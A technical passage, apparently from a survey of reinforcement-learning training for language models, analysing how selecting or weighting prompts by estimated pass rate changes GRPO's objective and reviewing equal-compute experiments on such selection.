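Suppose a stronger model solves a problem 90% of the time, but the model in training solves it only 10% of the time. With w = 4, the estimate starts at 0.9. After one success in eight real attempts, it falls to 0.38, compared with 0.20 if the trainer had started from a flat distribution. With w = 40, it would still be 0.77, and the trainer would keep treating a hard problem as easy. A selector that favors estimates near 0.5 might skip the problem from the outset and never make those eight attempts.

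Difficulty labels based on another model's results can fail when used to order training problems. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) labelled programming problems by a GPT model's pass rate and trained on them from easy to hard. The trained model scored 0.580, compared with 0.607 for random order. On Sudoku, where the label was the number of blank cells, easy-to-hard order scored 0.205 and random order 0.164. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent gain from ordering by difficulty on deductive reasoning, with either GRPO or supervised training.

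These experiments changed the order of the prompts and didn't select for a pass rate near 0.5, so they are only indirect evidence about selection. They do show that a plausible measure of difficulty can fail to help. Difficulty labels also go out of date, even when they come from the model being trained. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) measured difficulty with the model before training and found that the ordering became less accurate as the model changed during training. It therefore measures difficulty again during training, but only for the next batch of prompts.

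## What the training optimises when prompts are selected

Most selection methods favour prompts with estimated pass rates near 0.5. This raises the share of mixed groups, but it also changes how much each prompt counts, so training maximises a different quantity than it would on randomly drawn prompts.

### The objective behind each update

For one prompt, let S be the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the correct answers and F its average over the incorrect ones. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so the overall average is zero: pS + (1 − p)F = 0. The policy-gradient formula with b = 0 gives ∇p = pS. Combining the two equations gives

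∇p = p(1 − p)(S − F)

The difference S − F is the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, multiplies this contrast by p(1 − p). With large groups its update is therefore ∇p, and it maximises the average pass rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so its update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) · (S − F)

The left-hand side is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), because the derivative of that function with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) credits this result to two 2025 papers and points out that it holds only for rewards of 0 and 1. The result also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

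The arcsine curve is steep at both ends. Raising a pass rate from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, adds 0.64 to the objective, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.20.

Some researchers say that GRPO favours hard prompts, because its update multiplies ∇p by 3.3 at p = 0.1 and by only 2 at p = 0.5. Others, including Heckel and colleagues, say that it favours prompts of medium difficulty, because the same update multiplies the contrast by 0.3 at p = 0.1 and by 0.5 at p = 0.5. Both descriptions are correct, because they refer to different weights. The weight on ∇p measures how much a percentage point of pass rate is worth, and the weight on the contrast measures how strongly the update responds to a given difference between correct and incorrect answers. The weight on the contrast equals the weight on ∇p multiplied by p(1 − p).

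With eight rollouts per group, many groups at p = 0.1 have zero variance, so the average multiplier on the contrast is 0.21, compared with 0.3 for large groups. A prompt at p = 0.1 then has 0.45 times the weight of one at p = 0.5, compared with 0.6 times for large groups. The figures below are for large groups unless a group size is given.

### How selection changes the objective

If the trainer draws prompts with probability proportional to p(1 − p), the weight on the contrast under GRPO becomes proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, because a prompt's expected contribution is its chance of selection times its average update. This selection lowers the weight of a prompt at p = 0.1 from 0.6 to about 0.22 of the weight of a prompt at p = 0.5.

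| Update | Prompts drawn | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.1, relative to p = 0.5 | Weight on the contrast at p = 0.1, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | at random | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| GRPO | at random | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Dr. GRPO | in proportion to p(1 − p) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| GRPO | in proportion to p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Without selection, GRPO gives more weight to a percentage point gained at p = 0.1 than to one gained at p = 0.5. Selection reverses this order, so the training favours medium prompts in both units. The implied objective now has slope √(p(1 − p)), so it is flat near 0 and 1, where the arcsine curve is steep. Dynamic sampling has no such effect on the relative weights, as the earlier proof showed.

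In practice, training optimises this objective only approximately, because the trainer selects prompts using its estimate of p. A rule that takes the best-ranked prompts has no fixed objective of this kind, because a prompt's weight depends on which other prompts are available.

### Undoing the change with importance weights

A trainer can select prompts and still keep the original objective. If a prompt would normally come up with probability d(x) and the selector draws it with probability q(x), the trainer multiplies its loss by d(x)/q(x). The expected gradient is then

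Σₓ q(x) · [d(x)/q(x)] · g(x) = Σₓ d(x) g(x)

This is the same as without selection. What changes is the noise. Let m(x) be the mean squared length of the gradient from one group. The mean squared length of a weighted contribution is

Σₓ d(x)² m(x) / q(x)

If the gradients of different rollouts are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, m(x) is proportional to p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO and to U(p), the chance of a mixed group, for GRPO.

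If half the prompts in a training set have a pass rate p of 0.5 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.1, selection in proportion to p(1 − p) fills 74% of the batch with the easier prompts. The importance weights are 0.68 for the easier prompts and 1.89 for the harder ones. For Dr. GRPO, the mean squared length is the same as with random draws, and this holds for any training set in which every pass rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. For GRPO with eight rollouts, it is 12% higher than with random draws. If the harder prompts have a pass rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, their importance weight rises to 13 and the mean squared length for GRPO is 43% higher than with random draws.

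In the first example, even the best possible selection probabilities, which are proportional to d(x)√m(x), lower the mean squared length by only 6% for Dr. GRPO and 2% for GRPO. Skipping prompts that the model always or never solves helps much more. If they make up half of the training set, skipping them halves the mean squared length, and the direction of the expected gradient stays the same because these prompts contribute no reward gradient. By this calculation, apart from skipping these prompts, variance-based selection mostly changes the objective.

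Most selection methods omit importance weights, probably for several reasons. Many researchers want the extra emphasis on medium prompts, which the weights would remove. A rule that takes only the top-ranked prompts gives the others no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for that. q(x) is also awkward to calculate when Thompson sampling draws from a random pool of candidates. Finally, a rarely selected prompt with a weight of 13 could dominate the batch in which it appears.

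### What the common rules favour

Choosing the prompts with p nearest to 0.5 is the same as choosing those with the highest reward variance, because p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)². MoPPS selects prompts by how close p is to 0.5, while LILO, the method in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), selects them by p(1 − p), known there as learnability. The two rules can differ when the trainer is unsure of p, as the discussion of KGPS showed.

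The table compares several other rules under GRPO. Each figure is the weight on the contrast relative to a prompt at p = 0.5.

| Chance of selection | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all prompts | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Equal between p = 0.2 and 0.8, otherwise zero | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Proportional to p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Proportional to p(1 − p)³ | 0.70 | 1.46 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
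| Proportional to 1 − p | 1.08 | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

A band treats all the prompts inside it alike and excludes the rest, so a small error in the estimate near an edge can decide whether a prompt counts. A Beta density, proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), varies smoothly instead and lets the trainer move the peak. With a = b = 2 it is proportional to p(1 − p), and with a = 2 and b = 4 it peaks at p = 0.25. According to Heckel and colleagues, the training of the model Kimi k1.5 used the last rule in the table, which samples prompts in proportion to 1 − p.

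*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae et al., 2025) gives the best-known argument for selecting prompts of medium difficulty. It derives a lower bound on the KL divergence between the initial model and the optimal one, and the bound grows with the reward variance. On this view, prompts of medium difficulty leave the most room for learning.

However, a larger lower bound doesn't guarantee a larger divergence. For rewards of 0 and 1, the divergence can be calculated directly. The optimal model under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 1, the divergence of the initial model from the optimal one is 0.12 for p = 0.5 and 0.06 for p = 0.1, which is consistent with the argument. At β = 0.1, it is 4.3 for p = 0.5 and 6.7 for p = 0.1, so the harder prompt has more room for learning when the KL penalty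 is weak.

### Giving hard prompts more weight

Heckel and colleagues change the weight on each contrast directly, without changing how prompts are selected. Their Linear-R rule multiplies the contrast by 1 − p, which is the same as dividing ∇p by p, so it maximises the average of log p. Sqrt-R uses √(1 − p). Plateau-R uses 0.5 for pass rates below one half and GRPO's weight above it. For comparison, Uniform-R gives every contrast a weight of 1.

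They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on arithmetic puzzles with 16 rollouts per prompt. Its accuracy started at about 2.5% and reached about 74% under all the rules after 150 to 200 steps. GRPO, Uniform-R and RLOO (another mean-only method) then levelled off, while the three asymmetric rules rose to about 80%. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results. On school-level word problems, where Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3%, Plateau-R did slightly better than GRPO.

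The advantage disappeared when the model was already competent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 0.38 on MATH and finished between 0.53 and 0.56 with every rule. The advantage also disappeared for a distilled 1.5B reasoning model on harder mathematics.

Reducing the weight on easy prompts may matter as much as increasing it on hard ones. At p = 0.1, Uniform-R's weight on the contrast is 1, slightly more than Linear-R's 0.9, yet Uniform-R did no better than GRPO. The two rules differ mainly on easy prompts, where Linear-R's weight falls towards zero.

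Unlike GRPO, the asymmetric rules also penalise every answer in an all-wrong group. When Heckel and colleagues removed this penalty from Plateau-R on the arithmetic puzzles, training became less stable and the result was worse, though still better than GRPO's. In the Reinforce-Rej experiments described earlier, by contrast, removing all-wrong groups brought the largest gain. On the word problems, all-wrong groups dominated the gradient early in training, so Heckel and colleagues had to switch the penalty off for the first 50 or 100 steps.

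They derive the weight ω on ∇p that brings one prompt from a low pass rate to a high one in the least time. In their simplified model of training, the pass rate p changes at a speed of p(1 − p)ω(p)/β, and the total of ω over the range of pass rates has a fixed limit. The fastest choice is ω ∝ 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the weight GRPO uses. If each unit of time is multiplied by 1/p, to reflect the number of rollouts needed to find a success, the fastest choice is the weight Sqrt-R uses.

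The result depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the weight on the contrast, the first answer becomes Uniform-R. The theory also covers only a single prompt, so it can't be used to decide how to divide effort between prompts.

### Sampling more instead of weighting more

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, treat selection and weighting as two ways of doing the same thing. A prompt's total weight is

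w(p) = w_sample(p) · w_grad(p)

where the first factor is the relative number of rollouts and the second multiplies the gradient. To maximise log p, a trainer needs w(p) = 1/p, so a prompt at p = 0.1 needs five times the weight of one at p = 0.5. The trainer can multiply its gradient by five, generate five times as many rollouts, or split the factor by using √5 for each.

Multiplying the gradient and drawing extra rollouts are equivalent only on average. Multiplying the gradient has no effect on a group with no successes, whereas extra rollouts may include one. But Xiong and colleagues found that using extra rollouts alone used too much of the budget on hard prompts, and the average reward in the batch eventually fell. Splitting the factor between the two methods avoided this.

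Extra rollouts change the objective only if the trainer weights every rollout equally. If it first averages over each prompt's own rollouts, the extra ones reduce noise without changing the objective, much as importance weights do. The best allocation then depends on the objective, so noise reduction alone can't determine which prompts should get more computation. For the plain pass rate p, gradient noise is lowest when the number of rollouts is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which favours prompts of medium difficulty. For log p, it is lowest when the number is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), which gives a prompt at p = 0.1 three times as many rollouts as one at p = 0.5.

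The paper tests two kinds of method. One estimates pass rates in advance and uses them to set the number of rollouts. The other keeps sampling until it has enough correct answers ("positive") or enough of both correct and incorrect answers ("balanced"). It samples at most 32 rollouts per prompt and then trains on four of them. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four sets of mathematics problems.

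| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 45.3% | 102 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 46.1% | not given |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 47.3% | not given |
| DAPO | 45.9% | not given |
| Estimated allocation | 46.5% | 128 |
| Sequential, positive | 46.1% | 228 |
| Sequential, balanced | 47.6% | 290 |

The estimated allocation scores 0.4 points higher than GRPO with eight rollouts, which is the fairest comparison because the two use about the same number of rollouts. The balanced method matches GRPO with 16 rollouts while generating fewer, but each step takes 2.8 times as long as with plain GRPO at four rollouts. Its lead over GRPO with four rollouts grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points on a harder training set of problems that the untrained model had each solved only once or twice in 16 attempts.

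The success of the balanced method is not clear evidence for favouring hard prompts. It trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers where it can, but takes the baseline from the full set of rollouts. For a large set, this multiplies ∇p by

[p² + (1 − p)²] / [2p(1 − p)]

which is 4.6 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 0.5. The method therefore promotes very easy prompts as strongly as very hard ones. The text of the paper describes a further factor of 1/p, which would favour the hard side, but the published pseudocode leaves it out.

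Xiong and colleagues also say that DAPO's filter biases training towards medium difficulty. They cite DAPO's score of 55.8% on easy problems, compared with 61.5% for the untrained model and 71.5% for the balanced method. But the filter by itself doesn't change the relative weights, so the drop needs another explanation, or may be partly chance because this group contained only 63 problems.

Stopping as soon as a success appears also biases the observed pass rate upward. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the observed pass rate at the first success is 0.26 on average. A trainer that uses this figure to set the prompt's weight will treat the prompt as easier than it is.

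Moradi Kalarde and colleagues make the same choice in another form with AdaRoll-GRPO, which gives prompts unequal numbers of rollouts. Before training, they calculate which prompt should get the next rollout for every possible record of successes and failures in a small batch. During training, the method looks up the answer. In their illustration, four questions share 16 rollouts. Two questions get mixed rewards after two rollouts each, so the other two receive five and seven.

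Even if the loss averages over each prompt's own rollouts, this allocation moves weight towards prompts with p near 0 or 1, because larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. At p = 0.05, a group of 12 contains both 46% of the time, and a group of four only 19%. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy over GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 4.2 points on average. Adding it to Dr. GRPO and DAPO also improved accuracy in all 14. The gains were larger on datasets with a wide range of difficulty, as expected. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried six allocation goals and chose one by its accuracy on the test problems.

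### Signal against noise

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tries to determine when a preference for hard prompts helps. It multiplies the contrast by p(1 − p)^α, which gives Dr. GRPO at α = 1. This factor peaks at p = 1/(1 + α), so raising α moves the peak towards harder prompts, to 0.33 for α = 2 and 0.25 for α = 3.

Their analysis starts from the noise in the contrast. With G rollouts, about Gp are correct and G(1 − p) incorrect, so the variance of the measured contrast is proportional to

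1/(Gp) + 1/(G(1 − p)) = 1/(Gp(1 − p))

The best weight is the inverse of this variance, p(1 − p), if every prompt carries an equally strong signal, but it should be higher for hard prompts if they carry a stronger one. Decugis and colleagues calculate that, at an average pass rate of 0.5, α = 3 is worthwhile only if hard prompts carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as the average prompt.

A tilt also reduces the number of prompts that effectively contribute. Kish's effective sample size measures this number as M(E[w])²/E[w²] for M prompts with weights w. If half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.2 and half 0.8, the weights are equal at α = 1 and the effective number is M. At α = 3, the easy prompts have a sixteenth of the weight of the hard ones, and the effective number falls to 56% of M.

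The equal-signal case makes the strong assumption that all prompts give noisy measurements of the same direction of improvement, since inverse-variance weighting is the right way to combine noisy measurements of one quantity. If that were true, a trainer could use only prompts at p = 0.5. But if a hard problem requires a skill that medium problems don't teach, its gradient may be the only source of that skill, even though it is noisier.

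In experiments on 25,000 competitive programming problems, weights that peaked at pass rates between 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best results. A 7B model did better with α = 2, which raised pass@k by 5% over GRPO, while α = 1 worked better for a 32B model. Decugis and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems. But the two models also started from different pass rates, about 0.3 and 0.5, and the 32B model trained on a set without the easy problems, so model size may not explain why the best α differed.

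Their own method, FADE (unrelated to the pass-rate predictor with the same name), lowers α as the model improves. It sets α to 3(1 − p̄)/(2p̄), limited to between 1 and 3, where p̄ is a moving average of the pass rate. The preference for hard problems is therefore strongest at the beginning and ends when the average pass rate reaches 0.6. With FADE, the 7B model reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than with a constant α of 2. FADE also changes the balance between correct and incorrect answers as entropy falls, so the schedule for α doesn't account for the whole gain.

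These experiments changed the weights, not the choice of prompts. By the reasoning above, a selector with a target below 0.5 should have a similar effect on the objective. The comparison at equal compute includes a target of 0.25.

### Three narrower tests

*ReNCE* drops groups in which more than half of the rollouts are correct, and also tested this filter with DAPO. Compared with keeping all mixed groups, the filter raised the average score of the paper's own method from 58.9% to 63.0% but lowered DAPO's from 61.8% to 61.5%. Without the filter, the paper's method improved at first and then diverged, so the filter seems to prevent an instability in that method's loss. This isn't a general reason to drop easier prompts. All the runs used one 4B model, and the filter raised DAPO's score by 7.5 points on one year of a competition but lowered it by 5.0 points on another.

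In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) reject prompts of medium difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just two problems, one that it rarely solved and one that it rarely failed, with eight rollouts for each. The model is meant to learn what to do from the rare successes and what to avoid from the rare failures, to which GRPO gives advantages of about 2.65 and −2.65 respectively. The baseline used two problems with high variance.

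On the 2025 AIME, the model's pass@8 was 21.5% before training, 22.2% after training on the easy-and-hard pair, and 16.8% after training on the high-variance pair, the baseline. The new method therefore barely improved the model, and most of its lead came from the baseline making the model worse. The gains on an easier competition were more convincing, where pass@8 rose from 75.0% to 81.3% with the new method and to 77.9% with the baseline.

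The algorithm makes the result harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues replace the reward of 0 for a wrong answer with a penalty of −λ, but GRPO's normalisation cancels the change, because the numerator and the standard deviation both grow by a factor of 1 + λ. The update differs from ordinary GRPO's only because of a tiny constant in the denominator. Yet the model trained on the same two problems with ordinary GRPO scored 16.3%. This gap suggests that results vary widely between runs, or that some other setting differed.

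The baseline also does not test selection by p(1 − p), because its "variance" measures how much the accuracy on a problem changed during earlier training. That variance can be high for a problem the model now always solves.

A preference for hard examples did fail clearly in a study of images. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, trained a 3B model to find the object that would serve a stated purpose, such as something to hold soapy water. Training only on examples that the model had failed before reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy from 61.7% to 60.8% after 500 steps, while random examples raised it to 64.5%. (Another sentence in the paper gives 61.7% as the final figure, which would mean no change.)

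Sun and colleagues recommend a mix of 10% hard, 60% medium and 30% easy examples, defining a hard example as one the model solves exactly once in eight attempts. The mix has only a small advantage over random choice. A simpler rule centred on four successes in eight also reached about 65.4%, compared with 65.2% for their finished model.

The reward in this task depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the correct one, so the 0/1 derivation doesn't apply directly. When all eight boxes are wrong, GRPO can still magnify small differences in overlap, as in the paragraph-revision experiment. That may be why the unsolved examples did harm here, whereas an all-wrong group with 0/1 rewards would only waste computation.

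## Whether prompt selection still helps at equal compute

Most results so far compare methods after the same number of training steps or rollouts. Neither guarantees equal compute, and comparing at equal steps usually overstates the benefit of filtering or selection.

### What a count of steps leaves out

Dynamic sampling has the most obvious hidden cost, because a chart of accuracy against updates leaves out all the groups it generated and discarded.

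Pre-generation selection uses less compute, though a network that scores candidates still has to process each one. Some methods also use much of their compute before the first update. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, compared several methods over 1,200 steps each and described this as matched compute. Three of the methods trained on problems the model had failed in all 64 attempts. Finding those problems took 64 attempts at each of 2,000 candidates, or 128,000 rollouts, which the 1,200 steps don't include.

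Selection also changes how fast training moves through the data. A trainer that draws 24 candidate prompts and trains on eight of them gets through the training set three times as fast as one that trains on every prompt it draws. In a simple comparison with GRPO, any effect of this faster pace would look like an effect of the selection rule.

Counting rollouts measures compute better than counting steps, but it is still inexact. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes that answers in all-wrong groups are longer, so a rollout count understates the compute a filter saves by avoiding those groups. By the same reasoning, it also understates the compute used by a filter that seeks out hard prompts. Counting generated tokens accounts for answer length but ignores the time spent scoring prompts and updating the model.

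### A preregistered comparison

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both generated tokens and training time. Half of the study concerns dense rewards, which give separate credit to each part of an answer. GRPO with one of these rewards scored 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of generated tokens, because it needed many extra samples. The other half measures prompt selection in the same way.

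They trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on MATH problems with numeric answers. Each update used eight prompts with eight rollouts each and no KL penalty. Their main selection method, the critic filter, uses the same rule as PCL with a simpler predictor:

1. Draw 24 candidate prompts.
2. Predict the model's success on each with a linear regression on its hidden state at the end of the prompt. Refit the regression at every step on the results of the last 32 steps.
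3. Keep the six candidates with predictions nearest 0.5 and add two others at random.
4. Generate the rollouts and update the model.

Each run ended once it had generated a fixed number of tokens, including any it discarded. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the budget was 12.25 million tokens, enough for nearly 600 updates with plain GRPO. The score was the share of correct answers among eight attempts at each of 200 test problems. It came from the first evaluation after the budget ran out, so choosing the best checkpoint could not inflate any method's score.

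Before each experiment, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons. They kept these plans in the project's files instead of a public registry, so the evidence for when the plans were written is the file dates. They repeated most comparisons with many random seeds. Within a seed, both methods used the same stream of prompts and the same random numbers for evaluation, so each seed gave a paired difference.

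Repeating training runs with different seeds matters because the results can vary widely. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), plain GRPO with a 3B model ended at 7.7% accuracy on a number puzzle with two seeds and at 43% to 47% with the other two. A study with only one seed could have made almost any rival method look very effective or ineffective, depending on the seed.

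### Gains on two of six models

The table shows the critic filter's accuracy minus plain GRPO's at equal tokens, in percentage points. All six models trained on MATH problems from the three hardest of five difficulty levels. The last column gives the average predicted success of the 24 candidates over the run.

| Model | Seeds | Difference | 95% interval | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
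| Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | +1.7 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24 | +0.4 | −0.1 to 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 | +0.2 | −0.6 to 1.1 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | −0.2 | −1.5 to 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 | −0.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 | 0.68 |

The gains on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are small but well supported. Both appeared again with new seeds. On 1,543 MATH problems that no earlier experiment had used, the gains were 1.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. On GSM8K, which neither method used for training, they were 1.3 and 1.1 points.

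Even so, the filter failed to beat plain GRPO in 18 of the 60 pairs of runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a single pair could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first six seeds showed a gain of 1.0 point, but it disappeared on 18 new seeds.

Scoring the candidates made the runs on the two successful models 9% to 14% longer. At equal training time, the filter's lead was 1.0 point on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Singh and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. In the latest experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, the lead was only 0.4 points, and its interval included zero.

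The time penalty would probably be smaller in training with longer answers, because reading 24 prompts takes the same time however long the answers are. This study capped answers at 380 tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 768 for the other models.

### Random choice and cheaper rules

Singh and colleagues also trained on eight prompts chosen at random from the same 24 candidates, to separate the effect of the selection rule from that of moving through the data faster. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, random selection scored 0.1 points below plain GRPO, and it trailed the filter by 1.0 and 0.9 points in two experiments. The gain on this model therefore came from the filter's choice of prompts.

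The result on Qwen3-0.6B is less clear. Random choice trailed the filter by 1.7 points on 12 new seeds, but over 18 seeds it was 0.8 points ahead of plain GRPO, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.9. The study calls random choice and plain GRPO equivalent within two points, but that margin is wider than the filter's gain, so some of the gain could still come from moving through the data faster.

If prompt selection still helps at equal compute, a wider range of training prompts isn't the reason. Random choice used an average of 2,557 different prompts per run, while plain GRPO used all 3,458 because it goes through the whole set before repeating any.

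The study also tested three cheaper or simpler rules.

A history filter similar to GRESO predicts each prompt's success from its most recent group of rollouts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it gained 0.6 points at equal tokens. Because it needs no scoring pass, it also gained 0.7 points at equal time, slightly more than the critic filter. The critic filter did better early, leading the history filter by an average of 1.9 points in the first half of training. The history filter has no estimate for a prompt until the model has trained on that prompt, and the first pass through the data took almost a quarter of the budget.

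A filter that predicted success only from a problem's MATH difficulty level gained 0.2 points over plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which is indistinguishable from zero. The critic filter beat the difficulty filter by 1.5 points. Problems at the same level probably differ too much in difficulty for the level to be useful.

On the same two models, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points below plain GRPO because the discarded groups used up part of the budget. This result may depend on the learning rate, which the study didn't tune for dynamic sampling. The method acts much like a larger batch, and larger batches often work better with a higher learning rate.

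### When selection helps

With the critic filter, a larger rise in the share of mixed groups didn't predict a larger gain in accuracy, although producing more mixed groups is the usual argument for selection. The filter raised their share by 8 to 19 points in every setting that used the standard learning rate. The largest rise came when Qwen3-0.6B trained only on problems from the two easiest levels, but the filter ended 0.5 points below plain GRPO there. With the filter aimed at a predicted success of 0.85 on the harder problems, the share of mixed groups hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

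The difficulty of the candidate prompts was a better guide to whether the filter would help. After the first five settings, Singh and colleagues noticed that it had helped only where the candidates' average predicted success was below 0.5. When the average is below 0.5, choosing the prompts with predicted success nearest 0.5 moves training towards easier prompts and mainly removes all-wrong groups, whose share on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 36% to 24%. When the average is above 0.5, the same rule moves training towards harder prompts and mainly removes all-correct groups.

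They then preregistered six tests of this explanation. The table shows the filter's difference from plain GRPO in each, in points.

| Test | Candidates' predicted success | Prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, hardest level only | 0.39 | Gain | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | Gain | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | No gain | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, two easiest levels | 0.79 | No gain | −0.5 |
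| Qwen3-0.6B, filter aimed at 0.25 | 0.36 | No gain | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, filter aimed at 0.25 | 0.33 | No gain | −0.1 |

Five of the six predictions held. This is weaker support than it sounds, because eight of the twelve settings with the usual target of 0.5 showed no significant gain, so a prediction of no gain is likely to hold anyway. Only one of the two predicted gains appeared, and neither Llama model has shown a significant benefit.

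The last two tests are the most informative because they kept the model and the problems fixed and changed only the target. With the new target, the filter chose prompts that were harder than the average candidate. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower than with the usual filter on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point lower on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which removed the gain on both models. The share of mixed groups still rose, by 1.7 and 3.9 points respectively.

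This is evidence against favouring hard prompts from the start in short runs with small models, but it doesn't rule out favouring them later. In the arithmetic experiments of Heckel and colleagues, extra weight on hard prompts helped only after 150 to 200 steps. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found, over three seeds, that moving from medium to moderately harder prompts during training gave better results than staying with medium ones. Moving on to even harder prompts consistently lowered performance.

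The best direction may also depend on the model. *CircuitLens* (2026) ranks problems with a score based on the model's internal reasoning circuits. Its 7B model did better with low-scoring problems, which were less familiar to it, while its 1.5B model did better with high-scoring ones. The benefit depended on a varied training set, as selection beat random choice by up to 2.9% on a broad collection but had no detectable effect on a narrow one.

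Applying the 0.5 rule takes at least a short pilot run of plain GRPO, and the compute for that run should count toward the budget. Testing the model before training isn't enough, because the base model's accuracy on its first training prompts didn't distinguish the settings where selection helped from the others. The average reward during a plain GRPO run did distinguish them among the first eleven settings.

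### A lead that fades

The filter mainly sped up learning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points after three sixteenths of the token budget and shrank to 0.8 by the end. With the filter, both successful models reached plain GRPO's final accuracy using 78% of the tokens. This took 85% of the training time on Qwen3-0.6B and 87% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The history filter needed 89% of the tokens and 88% of the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the two filters saved about the same amount of time there.

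Singh and colleagues then doubled the budget for Qwen3-0.6B. The filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points at the original budget to 0.5 points (interval −0.5 to 1.6) at the doubled one. The filter also raised pass@8 by 1.3 points at the original budget, but that gain had disappeared by the end of the longer runs.

An earlier version of this experiment showed the filter 2.1 points ahead of plain GRPO at twice the budget. Its verifier accepted the last number in the text if there was no boxed answer, and in some runs the model gradually stopped boxing its answers. This affected 33 of 396 evaluations of plain GRPO and 4 of 396 for the filter. When the researchers trained with a verifier that required a box, plain GRPO ended 2.3 points higher than before and the filter's lead on the same seeds fell to 0.1 points, so most of its apparent lasting benefit had come from this problem with the baseline.

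A method that mainly speeds up early learning may also just be compensating for a learning rate that is too low. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate raised plain GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points, to the level the filter reached at the original rate.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the learning rate and holding it constant lowered the accuracy of both plain GRPO and the filter by about three points, and the filter kept its lead. When the learning rate instead started at the doubled value and declined steadily to zero, plain GRPO ended 0.5 points below the filter trained at the original rate. When both methods used this schedule, the filter led by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

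On these two models, selection helped about as much as a better learning rate. The test somewhat favours the baseline, because nobody tuned a schedule for the filter. When both methods used the doubled learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B, the filter led by 0.9 points, but the interval (−0.6 to 2.4) is too wide to determine whether the two improvements add up.

These runs were also short. The budget for Qwen2.5-1.5B allowed about 37,000 rollouts with plain GRPO, compared with 296,000 in the KGPS experiments and up to 737,000 in the MoPPS experiments. If selection only sped up early learning, its benefit should have faded in those longer runs, but the reported gains were larger. The weak random baselines in both sets of experiments may explain part of the difference. Selection may also prevent instability that appears only in longer training.

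The 380-token limit on answers may also have affected the results. At the start, 73% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers hit this limit, so the model partly learned to finish in time. Easier problems tend to have shorter solutions and may be good practice for that, which could be one reason why moving towards easier prompts helped. This effect would matter less if the limit allowed long answers.

### Other controlled comparisons

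*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a second random control. Its method, CROPI, selects problems by gradient rather than by uncertainty. It estimates each training problem's gradient from answers the model gave before training, and trains on the 10% of problems whose gradients best match those of a small validation set. It repeats the selection every 100 or 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 64.2% before training.

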